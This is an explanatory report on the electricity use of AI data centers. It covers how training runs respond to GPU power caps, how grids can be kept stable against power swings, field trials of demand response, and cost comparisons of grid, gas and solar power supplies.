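The most systematic measurements come from Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centers' power in this way. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) did 131 training runs on 8, 16 or 32 H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. They trained four openly available models in 25 configurations and repeated each configuration under different power caps, from 200 watts to the chip's full 700 watts.

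They summarize each configuration in a Power Flexibility Index (PFI), which compares the power saved with the speed lost. Let $P_i$ and $S_i$ be the power and speed under cap $i$, and $P_{\max}$ and $S_{\max}$ the values without a cap. The index is the average over $n$ caps:

$$\text{PFI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1 - P_i/P_{\max}}{1 - S_i/S_{\max}}$$

A 10% cut in power reduces training speed by 10% at a PFI of 1 and by 5% at a PFI of 2. All 25 configurations had a PFI above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67.

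The results depend on the kind of model. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The table gives the median PFI for each group and an estimate of the example cluster's loss from a four-hour cut of 30%. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes most of the computing in a frontier run.

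| Kind of training | Median PFI | Speed lost | Computing lost in four hours | Cost per MWh avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | 24% | $227,000 | $1,890 |
| Mixture-of-experts, pretraining | 1.43 | 21% | $201,000 | $1,680 |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 14% | $137,000 | $1,140 |

Capping power costs about half as much per megawatt-hour avoided as a four-hour pause, or less, but it is still far too expensive as a response to ordinary electricity prices. It is useful when the operator has already agreed to reduce load and a partial cut is enough.

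The difference between the groups comes from how heavily they use memory. A chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory before it can compute with them, and some jobs spend much of their time waiting for this. Under a power cap, an H200 slows its computing units but keeps its memory at almost full speed, so a job that was mostly waiting for memory slows only a little. Mixture-of-experts training puts more load on memory relative to its computing, and Colangelo and colleagues found that the configurations with the most memory activity tended to have the highest PFI. They found no such relationship among dense models alone.

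Six matched comparisons on H100s gave similar values, with a median difference of 3.5%. Newer chips may behave differently when their power is cut sharply. In Meta's tests, the GB200's memory bandwidth held steady down to 1,000 watts but was 15% lower at 800 watts.

The speed losses in the table are rough because dividing 30% by the PFI assumes that every cut is equally efficient, but the index is an average over caps from light to severe. Leaving out the 300- and 400-watt caps raised the index by a median of about 11%, which suggests that lighter cuts lose less speed per unit of power saved than the average. A 30% cut may therefore slow a dense model by somewhat less than 24%.

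However, the study measured only GPU power. Servers also contain processors, fans and network equipment, which a GPU cap doesn't control. GPUs account for a little over 70% of the power in Meta's racks. If the other equipment kept using the same amount of power, cutting the whole rack's power by 30% would require cutting GPU power by about 40%, and training a dense model might slow by nearly a third.

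The biggest gap is scale. The runs lasted 30 minutes and used at most 32 chips, while a frontier run uses thousands of times as many. A very large run may spend more time passing data between chips, and Ardestani and colleagues say that power doesn't usually limit that part of the work. A large run could therefore tolerate power caps better than a small one, but nobody has published comparable measurements at full scale. Emerald AI also has a commercial interest in showing that training is flexible, although Meta, which has no such product to sell, published figures that also suggest it is. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 96 chips in London that cut a mixed workload's power by about 30% within 40 seconds.

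### Power swings within a second

A training run's power demand is steady from hour to hour but swings rapidly within each hour. Power drops at the end of each step because the chips are waiting for one another's corrections. Saves, crashes and restarts also cause drops.

Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, put the drop in an H100's power draw at 80% within milliseconds. They estimate that the draw of a run on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. The same drop per chip would take 56 MW off the example cluster's load. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW a minute, so it would need about three to six minutes to follow, and the chips would be back at full power long before then.

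A city's power demand stays fairly steady because its millions of refrigerators and air conditioners switch on and off at different times. Bashir and colleagues call this load diversity and argue that grid planning has depended on it for a century. A synchronous training run lacks it because the chips start and stop work together, so its demand swings. These swings make the grid's voltage and frequency (the 50 or 60 cycles per second of alternating current) drift from their normal values. If the swings repeat at a rhythm to which generators or power lines are sensitive, the resulting oscillations can grow. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2019 disturbance in which an oscillation of one cycle every four seconds spread over hundreds of miles.

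The simplest remedy is to have the chips do pointless calculations whenever real work pauses, so that their power draw never drops far. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a setting for this that engineers named `pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup`. They estimate that the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale. At that rate, it would cost a few million a year for the example cluster.

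Lost speed could cost more. Meta's version runs continuously in the background and backs off when it competes with real work. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the swings caused by training from a region-wide cluster and slowed the run by less than 3%. A full 3% loss would cost the example cluster $63 million of computing a year, more than its entire electricity bill. Even a 1% loss would cost $21 million, so a remedy that doesn't involve the chips is worth looking for.

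Chip makers have begun to build such controls into their equipment. Nvidia puts capacitors, which store small amounts of energy, into the power supplies of its GB300 systems. They charge when the chips' demand dips and discharge when it rises. eeNews Europe notes that capacitors of this type can fail in hot conditions. At the start of a job, the system raises the power cap gradually, at a rate the grid can tolerate. If the work stops suddenly, the chips keep drawing power for a while, then reduce it gradually.

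Nvidia claims the new power supplies can reduce peak grid demand by up to 30%. Santiago Grijalva, an engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that this was "a moderate big deal", but limited to the company's high-end systems. According to Jensen and colleagues, the capacitors can only cover dips of up to about 60 milliseconds. For longer dips, the system has to limit the chips' power draw or burn extra power.

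Batteries can cover longer dips without wasting computing time. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Colossus site in Memphis. A battery at the site's grid connection protects the grid, but not the wiring and equipment inside the data center. Jensen and colleagues prefer to put a small battery and a filter at each rack. Their 10-kilowatt prototype spread sudden drops over thirty seconds or more, without changes to the training software. The design has not yet been shown to work at the scale of a data center.

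Batteries also wear out faster when they charge and discharge constantly, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out. The paper proposes starting jobs a few seconds apart so that their dips in power use don't coincide. That can help a site with many medium-sized jobs, but not one where a single run uses all the chips. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes batteries as promising but their control as an open problem.

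### Why weak grids make poor hosts

A grid is weak at a given place if a modest change in load there moves the voltage or frequency a lot. This is typical of remote areas with long, thin lines and few large generators nearby, and of small, isolated grids. A 56 MW swing is nearly 6% of the load on an island grid serving 1,000 MW, but 0.06% of the average load of about 94,500 MW on PJM, a grid in the eastern United States.

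Many places with cheap wind and solar power have grids that are weak in this sense. The heavy spinning parts of a conventional power station absorb small imbalances through their momentum. Wind and solar farms connect to the grid through electronics and don't provide this momentum automatically, although batteries and other equipment can make up for the lack.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a study by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, of what would happen if a power line fault disconnected many data centers at once. ERCOT set the safe limit for a sudden loss at 2.6 GW across Texas, but only 2.0 GW in West Texas, which has a lot of wind power. In its simulation, a fault disconnected at least 1.5 GW of data centers in West Texas. Adding large spinning machines called synchronous condensers next to every data center helped, but still left 1.3 to 1.9 GW at risk.

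The condensers are fairly cheap, at $10 million to $20 million for a gigawatt site, but dummy work can cost much more. A site where electricity is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves the example cluster $35 million a year, but if its grid can only host the cluster with smoothing that slows training by 2%, the owner loses $42 million of computing. Cheap power on a weak grid therefore saves money overall only if batteries or chip controls can do most of the smoothing.

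The owner may not be free to decide how much smoothing is enough. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites proposed connection requirements that would limit the size and rhythm of a data center's power swings. Jensen and colleagues report that some recent projects were refused a grid connection because of the instability training can cause.

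## How much power a working fleet can give up

A grid operator planning for load reductions needs to know how many megawatts a site can drop, and for how long. That depends on which jobs the chips are running and which of those jobs the owner is willing to slow or stop. Two field trials cut the power of small clusters by 25 to 40%, but records from a large production fleet suggest that its operator could readily give up only about 6% of the site's power.

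### The trials in Phoenix and London

Emerald AI, the company behind the power-cap measurements on H200s, ran both trials with its own control software. The first took place in May 2025 on 256 A100s in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes two events timed to local utilities' peak demand. Each time, the cluster had to lower its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold it there for three hours and return gradually without exceeding its earlier level. It met the target on both days.

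The team sorted the jobs into four tiers, which could lose 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of their speed over three to six hours. It put every pretraining job in the 50% tier and the fine-tuning jobs in the 25% and 50% tiers. The software did not slow inference in three of the four mixes of jobs, but could slow it by 10 to 50% in the fourth. Both events used pausing, combined with power caps in one and with giving jobs fewer chips in the other.

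Across 33 experiments, no job slowed by more than its tier allowed, but if every job had slowed to its limit, the cluster would have lost 25 to 38% of its computing, depending on the mix of jobs. The trial shows that software can cut power once the jobs' owners have agreed to the slowdown. It is weak evidence of what the owner of an important run would agree to, because its pretraining jobs were small, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 48 or 64 chips. On the example cluster, a run in the 50% tier could lose $360,000 of computing in a three-hour event.

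The London trial ran for five days in December 2025 on a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips, which drew 130 kilowatts together with their servers. Emerald AI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports that National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, and the research institute EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests, some without notice. After one surprise request, the cluster cut its power by 40% in about a minute. Other requests were for cuts of 10 to 40% lasting two to ten hours. In the ten-hour example that Emerald AI presents in detail, the cut was only 10%, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed.

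The jobs in London were mostly fine-tuning runs on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. None was a long pretraining run, and some started and finished several times an hour, which gave the software many chances to delay work. Emerald AI says its software protects urgent training and live inference, and slows less pressing work, such as fine-tuning that can wait until night.

Emerald AI has a financial stake in these results. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. However, the utilities set the targets in Phoenix, and in London the grid companies chose the timing and size of the cuts without telling Emerald AI in advance. The London measurements were also more complete. The Phoenix team recorded only the power of the GPUs, but a National Grid executive says in Nvidia's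 *Blowing Off Steam* that the London team also tested the processors and the total power of the computing equipment.

Neither trial tested a whole building with its cooling. Emerald AI and its partners planned to open Aurora, a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, in 2026. It would be about as large as the example cluster and more than 700 times the size of the London one.

### What Alibaba's records show

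Li's reconstruction of Alibaba's fleet covers jobs that customers and staff ran, rather than jobs chosen for a test. They included training, live inference, offline inference and development work, and each had a priority. Alibaba's scheduler can already interrupt low-priority jobs at short notice, so Li counts these as eligible for a load reduction and leaves everything else running.

The whole facility drew about 55.8 MW on average, including 29.4 MW for GPU jobs. Low-priority jobs used 5.99 MW of that 29.4 MW, but stopping them would save only 3.55 MW because the chips would stay on and keep drawing 2.44 MW. That saving is 12.1% of the power used by the jobs but only 6.35% of the facility's power. An operator who relied on the first figure and agreed to cut the site's load by 12% would be promising nearly twice what the fleet could deliver.

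The average also overstates what a grid operator could count on, since the supply of low-priority work rises and falls. Let $C_t$ be the eligible power in hour $t$. For a cut lasting $h$ hours, Li looks for the largest amount $k$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_t\left[\min_{0 \le j < h} C_{t+j} \ge k\right] \ge 0.95$$

If the request could come at any hour in the record, at least $k$ megawatts of eligible work would have been running throughout the event in 95% of cases. The value of $k$ shrinks as the event gets longer, because eligible work has to stay at or above that level in every hour.

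| Length of the cut | Dependable relief | Share of average facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% |
| 8 hours | 2.16 MW | 3.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% |

These figures assume that the operator can stop every eligible job and keep new ones off the freed chips. If it can do this for only half of the eligible power, the reduction is half as large. Nobody has measured what fraction is achievable on this fleet. The electrical figures are also estimates, though the eligible share of job power stayed between about 11% and 13% under different assumptions about chip power.

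Clusters can promise to give up a larger share of their power together than alone, because low-priority work rarely runs short everywhere at once. For a four-hour cut, a typical single cluster could reliably give up 38% of its average eligible power, and 13 clusters together could give up 66%. If the clusters had been independent, the figure would have been 73%.

Delaying jobs that were waiting to start would have freed little additional power. Li looked for high-priority training and offline inference jobs that had arrived recently and had already waited at least an hour. They would have added only 0.008 MW on average, and nothing in at least a tenth of the hours. This result reflects how Alibaba ran its queue, and another scheduling policy might have delayed more work without much harm.

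Stopped work also has to run later. Li estimates that after a four-hour cut of 2.32 MW, the fleet would need another 10.4 MWh to catch up, slightly more than it had saved, because some jobs repeat work done since their last checkpoint. If the fleet could spare 10% extra power, it would catch up in about four and a half hours. A frontier training run has no such spare power, so it would finish later.

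### Training and serving in simulations

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a large training site with inference sites on the same grid, which field trials with a few hundred chips cannot do. It simulates one day on a small test grid with a 300 MW training site and two 50 MW inference sites. The grid has two wind farms, but from mid-morning to mid-afternoon there is too little wind and too little transmission capacity to meet all the demand, so the data centers have to slow their chips or move requests between sites.

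Training accounted for 177 MWh (84%) of the reduction and inference for 33 MWh. The training site's largest cut was 65 MW, compared with 5.6 MW at the two inference sites together. The paper concludes that training is much more flexible than inference.

Most of that difference comes from size. Training would have used about 90% of the data centers' energy that day without the cuts, but it gave up a smaller share of its energy (2.5%) than inference did (4%). Training was more flexible only in the worst moments, when it dropped by about 22% of its rated power and inference dropped by about 10% of its peak demand.

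The result also depends on what Liu and colleagues assumed. They let the training site fall to 52% of its normal power, but let the inference chips slow only for requests that could wait, and then only to 78%. Real-time requests had to run at full quality. If the owner of the training run had refused to slow it, the result would have been reversed.

A serving fleet can also cut its power use without making users wait, by sending some requests to a smaller model. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, simulated this for 10,000 H100s, using a week of real chat traffic. Three quarters of the chips served a model with 70 billion parameters, and the rest served one with 24 billion. Each copy of the large model runs on four chips and answers seven requests a second, while each copy of the small one runs on a single chip and answers 6.25,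 so every request sent to the small model saves power.

The site drew 7.3 MW on average. Rerouting requests could cut that by 1.19 MW, or 16%, if either model could answer every request, and by 0.6 MW if only half the requests were suitable. The first 90% of the reduction took about ten seconds, and in one simulated event power stayed down for four hours.

This relief is smallest when the service is busy, because the small model's chips have little room for extra requests. With half the requests suitable for the small model, the available cut dropped to 0.49 MW in the evening, when demand on many grids is also high. At least 0.32 MW, or 4.4% of the site's average power, was available for 95% of the week. These figures depend on spare capacity, since Patel and colleagues scaled the traffic to peak at 60% of what the chips could handle. The figures also assume that an existing method can pick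 out the requests that a smaller model would answer equally well.

A fleet can also send requests to a different region. Williams and colleagues tested this with two 80-chip clusters, one in Virginia and one in Illinois, serving the same model to artificial traffic. They capped the power of the Virginia chips for three hours, and the system sent part of the work to Illinois. Users of the Virginia cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. The Illinois cluster's power rose by 3.1 kilowatts, so part of the load removed from one grid was added to another.

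### Why the trials and the records disagree

The Phoenix cut of 25% and Alibaba's 6.35% are shares of different totals. The Phoenix team measured GPU power, so it is fairer to compare its 25% with the 12.1% of job power that Li found, which narrows the gap by about a third.

The rest comes mainly from the choice of jobs. In Phoenix, pretraining was in the most flexible tier. Li puts high-priority training in a separate group with high-priority offline inference, because this work could perhaps run at another time but the records contain no evidence that its owners would allow it. This group used 9.7 MW, much more than the low-priority jobs.

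If the operator could also stop all the high-priority training and offline inference, that would free up roughly another 5.8 MW, for a total of 9.3 MW. This assumes the stopped chips would keep drawing the same share of their power as in Li's estimate for low-priority jobs.

| Evidence | Work open to cuts | Share of GPU or server power | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix trial | Pretraining, fine-tuning and some inference | 25% for three hours | Not measured |
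| London trial | Lower-priority jobs, mostly fine-tuning | 10% for ten hours, 40% at most | Not measured |
| Alibaba, as Li counts it | Low-priority jobs | 12% on average | 6% |
| Alibaba, with important batch work added | Also high-priority training and offline inference | About 32% on average | About 17% |

Alibaba's fleet could have matched the Phoenix cut if the important training had been included. The technical methods for cutting power are much the same in both cases, and how much power a fleet can give up depends on whether its owner will interrupt the main training run.

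In the trials, Emerald AI's software could also cap the power used by jobs that kept running, while Li considers only stopping whole jobs. Alibaba could presumably save some extra power with such caps, so 12% is a limit only on what it could save by stopping low-priority jobs.

### Will the owner interrupt the main run?

The price of electricity alone is unlikely to persuade the owner to give up much power. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) simulated 100 servers working through a queue of jobs that earned $2.30 per GPU-hour, and raised the electricity price for one hour. At $30/MWh, the site cut about 5% of its power by cooling the equipment in advance and moving small jobs that had been filling gaps between larger ones. Delaying other jobs began to pay only at about $600/MWh, and became significant above $3,000/MWh.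 That fits the example cluster's break-even price of $2,400 to $3,400/MWh.

A site with one large training run could give up even less power at ordinary prices, since it has no small jobs to move. Adjusting the cooling could still save a little power for an hour or so. Ji and colleagues also found that fuller sites are less flexible. In simulations where all the jobs were known in advance, the scheduler could cut power by 19.6% with 100 jobs but by only 4.9% with 200.

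They suggest that a company training its own models might accept delays for less money than a commercial cloud provider would, because no customer pays it for each job. This is possible if the company has slack in its schedule, but less likely if it is racing its competitors.

Emergencies are different because they are rare and the owner may have other reasons to cooperate. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports OpenAI's promise that, when extreme weather or other emergencies strain the grid, it will use less electricity at the American campuses it develops directly. Few companies that train frontier models have made public commitments of this kind.

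A site can keep a pledge to use less grid power without slowing any chips, so the pledge is weaker evidence about training than it may seem. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded an alliance to promote flexible data centers. Parker (2026) explains in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* that the alliance judges a site by the service it delivers to the grid, such as how fast it responds and for how long. Using on-site batteries or generators counts as much as delaying computing work, so an owner with enough of either could meet every request without slowing the main training run.

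### From a cloud fleet to a training campus

Alibaba's fleet had 17 clusters with many kinds of chips and a constant flow of jobs of differing urgency. A company's research clusters, where hundreds of experiments compete for chips, may be fairly similar, but a campus built for one frontier run is not.

Under Li's rule, a campus running one large job would have almost no power to give up, because that job has the highest priority. If the owner agreed to pause the job, the example cluster could drop 70 of its 100 MW, and the idle machines would draw the other 30 MW. Alibaba's 6% falls between these two cases and is not a good estimate for either.

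The mixture of jobs also made the trials easier, because Emerald AI's software could pause some jobs, slow others and leave the most important ones untouched. In a synchronous run, the practical choices are to slow every chip or stop the whole run. If the run responds like the typical dense model in Emerald AI's tests, capping GPU power at 25% below its usual level for three hours would cost the example cluster about $140,000 of computing, and the site's total power would fall by less than 25%.

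In Alibaba's fleet, longer cuts are less dependable because low-priority jobs come and go. But a single run that lasts for months provides the same relief in the twenty-fourth hour of a pause as in the first, although it loses more computing the longer the pause lasts.

Li warns against treating the 12.1% as a constant for AI data centers. Even within Alibaba, the dependable relief for a four-hour cut ranged from 1.90 to 2.77 MW in different 30-day periods. Li also tested two simple assumptions that appear in grid-planning studies. Assuming that 20% of the facility's load was available would have overstated the dependable relief by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5, and assuming that all of it was available would have overstated it by a factor of 18 to 22. At a training campus whose owner has agreed to stop on request, assuming that the full load is available would overstate the relief by less than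 half. Without that agreement, even the 20% assumption could be far too high.

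## Choosing between the grid, gas, solar and surplus renewable power

An owner who won't interrupt the main training run needs a power supply that is affordable, available soon and rarely interrupted. For the example cluster, a $10/MWh price difference is worth $8.8 million a year, and each 1% of hours with power is worth $21 million a year. A month's delay in starting costs $175 million if the owner values the lost computing at the full rental price.

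By these figures, the start date should usually matter most. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) tested this across the continental United States in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*.

### Four supplies compared

The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, divided the map into 4,317 hexagons and designed power supplies for the same cluster at the center of each. The cluster has 100,000 H100s training around the clock, with each GPU-hour worth $2.40, so it is almost identical to the example cluster. Its supply has to handle a peak of about 131 MW.

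One option is a grid connection at the state's industrial electricity price, and another is an on-site gas plant with diesel backup. The other two are off-grid solar farms with batteries, one running on alternating current (AC), like the grid, and one on direct current (DC). Solar panels, batteries and chips all use DC, so an all-DC site needs no inverters to convert the power to AC. This makes it 18% cheaper on average. However, some DC safety equipment is not yet on the market, and nobody has tested a complete system at 100 MW or more.

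The table compares the options in West Texas. The gas price comes from S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) and is for a 627 MW site. The example cluster is smaller, so its gas plant would cost somewhat more per megawatt-hour. The other prices and all the start dates are from Newkirk and colleagues.

| Supply | Price | Yearly bill, example cluster | Ready after | Hours of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
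| Grid | $55/MWh | $48 million | 3 years | Nearly all |
| On-site gas | $61/MWh | $53 million | 4 years | 91% without backup |
| Solar and batteries, DC | $270/MWh | $237 million | 2 years | 99% |
| Solar and batteries, AC | $330/MWh | $289 million | 2 years | 99% |

Solar is by far the most expensive per megawatt-hour here, and it is rarely the cheapest anywhere. To compare it fairly with slower supplies, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of lost computing to the cost of energy:

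$$\text{adjusted cost} = \frac{\sum_t (C_t + L_t)/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}{\sum_t E_t/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}$$

Here $C_t$ is the owner's spending to build and run the power supply in year $t$, $E_t$ is the energy it delivers that year, and $r$ is a discount rate of 7%, which gives later costs and energy less weight. $L_t$ is the value of the computing lost that year because the power is not yet on. It equals idle hours times 100,000 GPUs times $2.40 per GPU-hour.

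With this addition, DC solar becomes the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, because gas plants take four years to build and places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid power too. If gas plants could be ready in three years, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

In Texas, solar costs $215/MWh more than the grid, or $188 million a year for the example cluster. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, that comes to about $2.1 billion. Solar is ready a year earlier, and a year of computing is also worth about $2.1 billion, so the two options are about equally good. In a state with the same prices but a longer wait for the grid, solar would be clearly better.

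| Solar's head start over the grid | GPU-hour value at which both cost the same |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.50 |
| 2 years | $1.20 |
| 3 years | $0.75 |

The national median of this indifference point is $1.61, but it falls below $1 in very sunny regions and exceeds $4 in cloudy ones. In October 2025, when the one-year contract price of an H100 was $1.70, solar would have beaten the grid in just over half of the country. At $2.40 it beats the grid in 85%, so a change in rents within a single year can change which option is better in about a third of the country.

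The 85% is a share of land, but an owner who can build anywhere needs only one good site, so the useful comparison is between the best solar locations and the best grid locations. Solar power at a dry site in western Colorado costs $210/MWh. It is a better choice than a Texas grid connection that arrives a year later if a GPU-hour is worth more than about $1.80. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, solar is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin than a reader might infer from the map.

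The waiting times for grid connections are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long large users wait, so they used the waiting times for power plants instead. Their model also leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which would make grid power more expensive.

### Why five cloudy days set the price of solar

Newkirk and colleagues' design for 50,000 GPUs in southern California has 447 MW of solar panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. The example cluster would need double that, or about 890 MW of panels on nearly six square miles of land. The panels' capacity would be nine times the cluster's average load, and the batteries could supply that load for about 21 hours.

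If the panels average 28% of their rated output, as S&P Global assumes for West Texas, they can produce about 6,000 MWh on a normal day, while the cluster needs 2,400 MWh. The extra panels cover long cloudy spells. Batteries can carry the cluster through one night but not five dark days, so the panels have to produce a full day's supply from weak light. With this many panels, about 40% of normal sunshine is enough. On most other days, the site uses less than half of what it could generate.

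The price of solar power follows the least sunny five-day stretch of the year much more closely than the yearly total of sunshine. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same amount of sun over a year, but solar power costs $610/MWh at the California site, nearly three times as much as at the Colorado site.

This also helps explain why S&P Global puts solar and batteries in West Texas at only $130/MWh. Its design is based on average conditions, with panels rated at 4.3 times the load and about 14 hours of storage, and it would not fully power the site through several cloudy days in a row. Other assumptions also differ, but much of the gap is probably the cost of powering the site through those days.

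Even the more expensive design may be slightly too small, because Newkirk and colleagues used a typical year's weather, which leaves out the worst spells of a decade. When they repeated the calculation for each real year from 2010 to 2023 at 28 sites, the average cost was about 4.5% higher.

### What a delay really costs

The formula counts the chips as idle from the first day of construction. This looks like a serious flaw, because no owner would buy 100,000 GPUs and leave them in boxes for two years or more.

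Newkirk and colleagues reply that the starting date hardly matters. No site has power during the first two years, so every option loses the same amount of computing and the loss cancels out of the comparison. The difference comes from the period when a solar site would already be running and a grid site would still be waiting. They concede that part of solar's head start is wasted if the chips arrive after the solar site is ready. If the chips arrive in month 36 and the grid connection in month 48, solar's useful lead is one year instead of two.

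This answers the objection about the first two years, but the formula still values every hour of the lead at the full rental price. An owner that expects to wait until month 48 can order the chips to arrive then. It loses the rent it could have earned but also puts off paying for the chips and the building, so its real loss is the profit.

Epoch AI's model of ownership costs gives a rough estimate of the profit. Excluding electricity, ownership costs about $1,100 per megawatt-hour used, or $1.10 an hour for a chip that uses one kilowatt. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, that leaves a profit of about $1.30 before electricity. This is below the median indifference point of $1.61, so solar would beat the grid in fewer than half of locations.

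The result is different for newer chips, which earn more per unit of power. At $9.52 an hour and 2.5 kilowatts, a B200 brings in about $3,800 per megawatt-hour. Subtracting the same $1,100 leaves $2,700, which is more than an H100's $2,400 before any subtraction. At those rents, solar would keep its lead in most of the country even if only profit counts. The owner would have to expect rents to stay that high for several years, because the head start begins only two years after construction starts.

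An owner who already has the chips could also install them somewhere else. Space in a shared data center in a large city rents for $1.92 million to $2.04 million per megawatt per year, according to *Curtail to Compute* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). For the example cluster, that is only about 20 to 25 cents per GPU-hour. If such space were available, the owner could wait for a grid connection and lose very little. But tenants sign up for 73 to 83% of new capacity 18 to 24 months before it opens, and few buildings have 100 MW to spare. A company with several sites of its own has a better chance of finding room.

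For a developer racing its competitors, the loss could be well above the rental price, as in the earlier example of a model earning $4 billion a year. A landlord that can postpone buying its chips should therefore value speed at about half the H100's rent, while a developer that already has chips and nowhere else to put them should value it at the full rent or more.

### How fast gas can be built

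Solar's large lead over gas depends on how long gas plants take to build. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a turbine arrives after three years and that 30% of the construction work can't be done until then. Manufacturers' waiting lists are often longer, at four to seven years.

Some developers have been much faster. xAI built its Colossus 1 site in a few months with mobile gas turbines and connected it to the grid later, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* proposes the same order for other sites. Under this plan, on-site gas generators and batteries begin powering the cluster after about 24 months, the grid connection follows after 48 to 60 months, and the owner then keeps some of the generators as backup.

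If gas is ready as soon as solar, the value of lost computing is the same for both, so only the price of energy matters. Gas is usually cheaper at this size. In eastern Colorado, Newkirk and colleagues find that gas becomes cheaper than DC solar at about 30 MW, because large gas plants cost less per megawatt and burn less fuel per megawatt-hour. Gas is therefore the better choice in most places for an owner who can get turbines within two years.

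But the price gap is small compared with the cost of a delay. At S&P Global's prices, gas would save the example cluster about $60 million a year compared with solar. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, those savings are worth about $730 million, or the value of a little over four months of computing. Solar is therefore the better choice at those prices if it would be ready more than about four months sooner than gas. It would need a longer lead if the solar farm were built to cover 99% of hours.

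Gas is attractive as a temporary supply because the owner pays high prices for only a few years. If rented generators cost $200/MWh more than the grid, two years of using them would cost the example cluster an extra $350 million, while two years of computing are worth $4.2 billion. A solar farm is less suited to this role because nearly all of its cost comes at the start, so switching to the grid after two years saves very little unless the owner can sell the panels and batteries.

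Gas projects can also face local opposition. Axios reports that in July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI that would run on fuel cells, which could contribute to years of delay. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over Colossus 1. Solar farms need far more land than gas plants and may also face opposition, but Newkirk and colleagues assume that buying the land causes no delay.

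Far more planned data centers would generate some power on site than would rely on it as their main supply. Axios cites one research firm's count of 59 planned data centers with their own generation, about 90 GW in total. Another firm counts only 12 projects that would use on-site generation as their main supply, with 10.6 GW in total.

### How many hours of service are worth paying for

S&P Global puts a gas plant's unplanned outages at 2% of the time and its maintenance at 7%, so a site with a single plant and no backup would be without power for 788 hours a year. The example cluster would lose $189 million of computing in those hours, more than three times its yearly electricity bill at $61/MWh. A spare turbine or diesel generators are worth buying if they cost less than that loss.

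With solar, each extra hour of service costs more than the last, because the site needs more panels and batteries to cover rarer and longer cloudy spells. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that running for 99% of hours instead of 90% is worth about $200/MWh in computing that the owner would otherwise lose. The figure is similar for the example cluster, where the extra 9% of hours is worth $189 million a year, or $216 for each megawatt-hour the cluster uses.

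They compared this value with the cost of a larger DC solar system in each climate zone of the continental United States. Going from 90% to 99% was worth the money everywhere except Seattle. Going from 99% to 99.9% was worth only about a tenth as much, and the value of computing alone didn't justify it anywhere. At the November 2026 rent for B200s, that step would be worth about $34/MWh instead of $22, which is still small compared with the price of solar power.

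The missing 1% is 88 hours a year, mostly during long cloudy spells when the batteries run low. The operator can predict these shortfalls hours ahead and either plan a pause or cap power when the clouds arrive to make the stored energy last longer. Newkirk and colleagues don't model these measures, and they expect a well-run site to exceed 99%.

Evidence from working solar sites is still limited. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a small off-grid site that the cloud company Crusoe built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials. The site was running within about four months and had power 99.2% of the time over its first seven months. That is close to the 99% in the model, but seven months may not include the worst weather of the year, and the site started with four small data-center modules.

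Gas sites have had long outages too. Axios reports that the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, and it ran on diesel instead. A day without any power would cost the example cluster $5.8 million. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

### Mixing solar and gas

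Adding generators to a solar site can save money because covering the last few cloudy days with panels and batteries is so expensive. Vernon's *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* modeled off-grid sites in the southwestern United States and found that the total cost was usually lowest when generators supplied about 1% of the year's electricity. At that share, a 100 MW data center in Yuma, Arizona, would need 526 MW of panels, and the whole system would cost about $700 million after a federal tax credit.

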